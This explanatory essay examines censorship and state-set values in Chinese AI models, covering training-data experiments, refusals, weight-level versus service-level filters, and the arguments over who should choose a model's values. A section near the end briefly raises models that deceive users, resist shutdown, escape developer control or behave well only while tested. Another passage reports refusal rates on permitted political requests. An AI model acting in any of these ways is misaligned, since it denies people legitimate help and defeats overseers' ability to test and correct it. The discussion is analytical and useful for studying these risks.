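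To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news or a random sample of Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The model originally answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

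Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to Beijing 75 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time. An AI judge found the same tendency in newer models, choosing the answer to the Chinese prompt 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

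State media in the training data would produce this pattern, but Chinese writing may favour China for other reasons too, and the companies don't publish their training data. A comparison across 37 countries gives the state media explanation some further support. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English.

Some pro-government answers from Chinese models would therefore probably appear even without AI regulation. Training data explains refusals less well, because the GPT models that Pan and Xu tested had also learned from Chinese text and almost never refused.

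American models do refuse some requests about China. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reports in *An Export We Don’t Want* that the models it tested refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism concerning countries that punish it, including China, and 14 per cent of those concerning freer countries. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The board could not determine the causes, according to Fortune (2026). One possible cause is a general caution about local law. In one refusal concerning Xi, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick cited the risk that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China.

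### Weights and service filters

The clearest evidence that censorship is built into a model's weights comes from models that researchers can download and run without the developer's service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions in English that DeepSeek's R1 censored, excluding those that American models treated as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97 per cent of these cases, and refused to answer in the rest. The downloadable model censored these questions too, so a company in Berlin that runs R1 on its own computers gets the same censorship.

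Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the same questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's official site. So QwQ's restrictions seem to come mostly from the service, while many of R1's are in its weights.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had given censored answers to. They may also have missed QwQ answers that were slanted but not refusals. But R1 also censored heavily on a new set of questions. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and for 66 of those subjects, R1 censored its answers to all 30 questions.

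R1 also censored mainly its answers to direct questions, rather than whole subjects. It summarised and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted, with no sign of censorship. Under the same law, DeepSeek released six smaller models, trained using R1's output, that censored far less, at most 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 questions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 with a version from before its later training. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched that of the finished one on harmless text. The two still differed sharply on sensitive questions about China, while the same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such difference. This suggests that the later training made Qwen2.5 sensitive to these topics, but not that Alibaba intended it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing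 with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports that both R1 and Qwen3 have an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions.

Service filters are easiest to see when they return an error instead of an answer. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could reply. Filters can also catch requests that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested how well models understand financial documents and found that models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts, mainly because the documents mentioned Chinese leaders. No other model in the test refused any.

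The financial test also showed that an intermediary can hide a developer's filter, so the same model may refuse on one service and answer on another. Researchers can separate the model's own behaviour from the filter's effects for R1 or QwQ by running the weights themselves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't do this for models with private weights.

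## Whose values: the arguments for and against a state-set answer

Experiments show how Chinese models behave, but they can't settle whether a government should be setting the limits in the first place. The case for letting it do so has four steps:

1. Every AI model carries some values.
2. A model can't choose its own values, so people have to.
3. For a service open to the whole public, that choice belongs to the country's lawful authorities.
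4. The state may therefore set the values.

Chinese officials and scholars tend to defend one step at a time, and some of them disagree.

### Every model carries some values

Jiang Yong (2026), in *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴*, argues that AI has no consciousness or purpose, but that people's value choices enter through its design and use. Jiang teaches Marxism at Nanjing Normal University and published the piece in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper aimed at intellectuals. A commentary on the paper's website, *人工智能当有四重“文心”* (2026), compares Western models, which learn mainly from English text, to a steamroller that flattens the world's cultures. Liao Fan (2026), who heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the opposite view in *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理*, arguing that AI is neutral in itself, like any other technology, and that the consequences depend on how people use it.

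The experiments support Jiang. Hu and Yan (2024), in *生成式人工智能的价值对齐比较研究*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 major news stories. The values built into the two models differed clearly by country, and Ernie's were closer to those China officially promotes.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used surveys of moral values and found that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite the rule. They may have inherited these values from English training text and American training methods. A model can learn the official line on world news and still answer questions about everyday morality as an American would. The rule may therefore leave many of a model's values unchanged.

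### Someone has to choose them

The Party journal 红旗文稿 published a similar view of AI as a tool. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei writes that AI has no value judgement or moral responsibility, and that people want it to extend human abilities and "the will of society". But Yang doesn't explain who speaks for society.

Developers can also leave a model's values to chance, as the survey findings suggest some have. But a company that notices a slant in its model and launches it anyway has chosen to accept that slant. Some choice is unavoidable, though one body doesn't have to make it for everyone. Companies could offer models with different principles, or let users adjust a model within legal limits.

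Researchers in the field often treat the question as open. In the talk *Value Compass Leaderboard*, Microsoft researcher Yi begins by asking what developers are aligning models with. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, a Chinese article, asks what the standard should be when societies' values differ so much, and warns that a purely technocratic answer may create new ethical risks. The official list of twelve core socialist values does offer Chinese engineers a ready-made framework. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules for training models, sorts its rules into the list's three levels of national, societal and personal values.

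### The country's lawful authority

Chinese officials defend the state's role mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Zhuang Rongwen (2026), in *把握数智发展时代潮流*, bases AI policy on Xi Jinping's "four principles" for cyberspace, the first of which is respect for cyber sovereignty. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi (2026) called for international cooperation on AI. He said that AI should not erode any country's cultural distinctiveness and that the "common values of all humanity" should shape AI's values. He did not mention core socialist values.

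Wang Junsheng (2026), in *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会*, argues that Western AI follows the logic of capital, while China's serves the public interest. This contrast is too simple, because Alibaba and Baidu also seek profit.

A better argument is that the law already limits what every public business may do, and few people would let a chatbot company decide for itself whether defamation law applies to it. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor, makes this kind of argument in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, which the Party's theory journal reprinted. Cowhig (2026) translates the article's opening into English in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Zou praises the Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026, which makes a provider liable if it fails to act in time after someone reports that its AI is defaming them or invading their privacy. Zou also rejects the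 idea that stricter rules always mean more safety, and wants lawmakers to keep adjusting the rules as the technology changes.

This is a good defence of legal limits on AI, but it doesn't extend to the values rule, which Zou never mentions. Zou's main examples are face-swapping and voice-cloning, which harm identifiable people who can complain and sue. When the offence is "harming the national image", the injured party is instead the state, which also writes and enforces the rule.

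### Can the public contest the list?

A defender could reply that the values are in the constitution, added by an amendment that the legislature approved by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. But the Party controls who sits in that legislature, and the same vote abolished the limit on presidential terms, so the result is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

Many Chinese people may well endorse the twelve values, since few people anywhere oppose integrity or friendliness. But the test before launch checks models against a list of banned content, and people can endorse the values without endorsing the bans. Because the bans cover some of the speech citizens would need to argue against them, public silence about the list is weak evidence that people agree with it.

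Companies and scholars helped change the rule in 2023. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese researchers held roundtables and proposed specific changes to the April draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text adopted many of the researchers' suggestions. Singer and Sheehan connect this flexibility to China's weak economy at the time and the technological gap that ChatGPT had exposed. In their account, the government tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong.

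Those changes mostly helped companies, while the list of banned content grew. The Interim Measures also set out no way for users to appeal when a provider wrongly blocks them.

Chinese critics who publish on AI regulation often object that it hinders technological development. Singer and Sheehan cite an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, argues that "risk anxiety" can come to dominate regulation, and that laws built around lists of risks may not fit what the technology can do. The article isn't about core socialist values, but its criticism could apply to a standard that lists 31 risks. Neither objection addresses whether citizens should be able to reject the state's values, perhaps because that question is much riskier to raise in China.

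### Companies have no mandate either

AI companies outside China also choose values for millions of people who never voted for them. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model, but it decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers. This lends some support to Wang's complaint about the power of a few Western technology companies.

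Someone who dislikes Claude's principles can switch to another model and criticise Anthropic in public, though switching is a limited remedy when only a few companies make the best models. In mainland China, every public generative AI service has the same legal duty to uphold core socialist values, and the authorities can block foreign services. The companies' lack of a mandate is a reason to look for a fairer way to choose a model's values, but it doesn't give the Party a mandate.

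Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks for one in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory. He discusses three approaches:

- Find principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are a candidate.
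- Ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.
- Combine people's actual views through voting or public deliberation.

China's twelve values and the bans on promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred might work well as shared principles. The ban on inciting subversion would work less well, because people who want a different political system could not accept it as fair. Behind the veil of ignorance, someone who didn't know whether they would be a provincial official or a farmer with a grievance would have good reason to reject a chatbot that won't help organise a lawful petition. In one experiment, Kimi refused to help with such petitions for Chinese cities. As for public deliberation, the CAC gave the public about a month to comment on the 2023 draft but did not put the values themselves to a vote.

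A Party theorist could object that Gabriel's approach comes from liberal philosophy and assumes that a rule must be acceptable to each individual. But the CAC's procedure also falls short of a standard set in the Party's own press. People's Daily's *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* (2026) names peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom as the common values that should shape AI. It calls for respect for differences between countries' policies, but also for transparent algorithms, public oversight and public participation in algorithmic decisions that affect people's rights. The CAC doesn't publish the tests it runs on models before launch.

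The four-step argument therefore supports a state's authority to set some limits on public AI services, but it doesn't justify every limit on the Chinese list. The need for strict political limits is also weaker for chatbots than for social media. Singer and Sheehan point out that a disapproved answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions.

### The American order

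The United States has also specified values for AI, though only for models that the federal government buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Neutral models must not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying these principles to contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

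Like the Chinese rule, the order uses broad words that companies have to turn into model behaviour. It also takes a political position in the name of neutrality, because it treats diversity policies as dogma and many Americans don't see them that way. It could affect ordinary users if a company retrains its main model to keep federal customers.

An American company that rejects the terms, however, loses federal sales but can still offer its model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that fails the filing can't launch its service to the public. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Companies can meet part of the order's neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models, whereas the Chinese rule doesn't let them keep a political slant by disclosing it.

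### Is this alignment?

In AI research, alignment covers a system's goals as well as its answers. A model can avoid every banned topic and still deceive its users or resist being shut down. ChinaTalk argues that much of what is called AI safety in China is closer to ideological compliance. By its account, the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely emphasise misalignment or the risk of models helping people with weapons, and regulators have hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies scored badly on tests of such risks. It also expects keyword lists and fixed question banks to work badly for AI agents, which browse the web, make payments and operate other software.

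The experiments fit this view. DeepSeek's R1 gave stock answers to direct questions about sensitive subjects but summarised censored articles on request. That looks more like a learned response to certain questions than a commitment to any value. Safety training outside China can be just as shallow.

Bit Wise suggests that the system has more potential, because regulators' power to hold back a model before launch could become a formidable tool for governing the risks of more advanced AI. A government that already has testers and test accounts, and is used to withholding approval, could add a test for deception or cyberattacks without building a new institution.

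The filing process can miss some of these risks, though. A company that uses a dangerous model only in-house doesn't have to file it. A model could also escape its developer's control during training, months before anyone applies to launch it. Testers who can spot a forbidden answer about Taiwan may not be able to detect a model that behaves well only when officials are testing it.

Chinese officials now talk about such risks. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI, and that 16 Chinese companies announced safety commitments around the start of 2025. In his July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for timely measures against loss of control. Zhuang lists autonomous intrusion by AI agents among the new security risks. According to an AI-written summary that Cowhig (2026) posted in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*,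 a May 2026 government document on agents names loss of control during operation as a danger and calls for audits, safety tests and limits on agents' behaviour.

The 2025 standard for launch tests still has no test for loss of control, and it dropped its predecessor's warning about such risks. In September 2026 TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions updated risk categories and the principle of keeping AI "safe and controllable". But the framework is guidance and doesn't add a test that a chatbot must pass before launch.

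### A developer outside China

A company in Nairobi could download the weights of a Chinese model and build a civics tutor for Kenyan schools. The Interim Measures would not apply to the company or the pupils. Many developers are in a similar position. Wang puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and presents them as a benefit that China shares with the world.

The pupils may get Chinese political messaging even when they ask about Kenya. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence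 about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The switching depended on the topic of the question but not on the country's relations with China.

The results also varied widely by model and language. On the ten most sensitive topics, GLM-5 inserted substantial Chinese messaging in 8 per cent of its English answers and 62 per cent of its Mandarin ones. Qwen 3.5 did so in about 14 per cent of its answers in both languages. Even a question about food in Taiwan could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

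CEIAS attributes these answers to Chinese regulation, but its experiment couldn't show that. CEIAS asked each question once in each language, had Claude score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary whose hosts may add their own instructions, so the downloaded weights might behave differently. Still, R1's weights are censored wherever they are run, and the harm may extend beyond political answers. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a sensitive subject such as Tibet.

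The argument for the rule doesn't support this outcome. China's government is not the lawful authority for Kenyan schools, and its own principle of sovereignty counts against it setting the political content of their lessons. A defender could answer that nobody forced the company to use a Chinese model, and that an American one would also carry values Kenyans didn't choose. That is a fair answer to the company, but the pupils had no say and may not know where the model came from.

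The Nairobi company can at least change the model, which it couldn't do if the weights were private. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. If the Nairobi company does the same, it will have to decide, without a mandate from voters, what a Kenyan pupil should read about Taiwan or press freedom.
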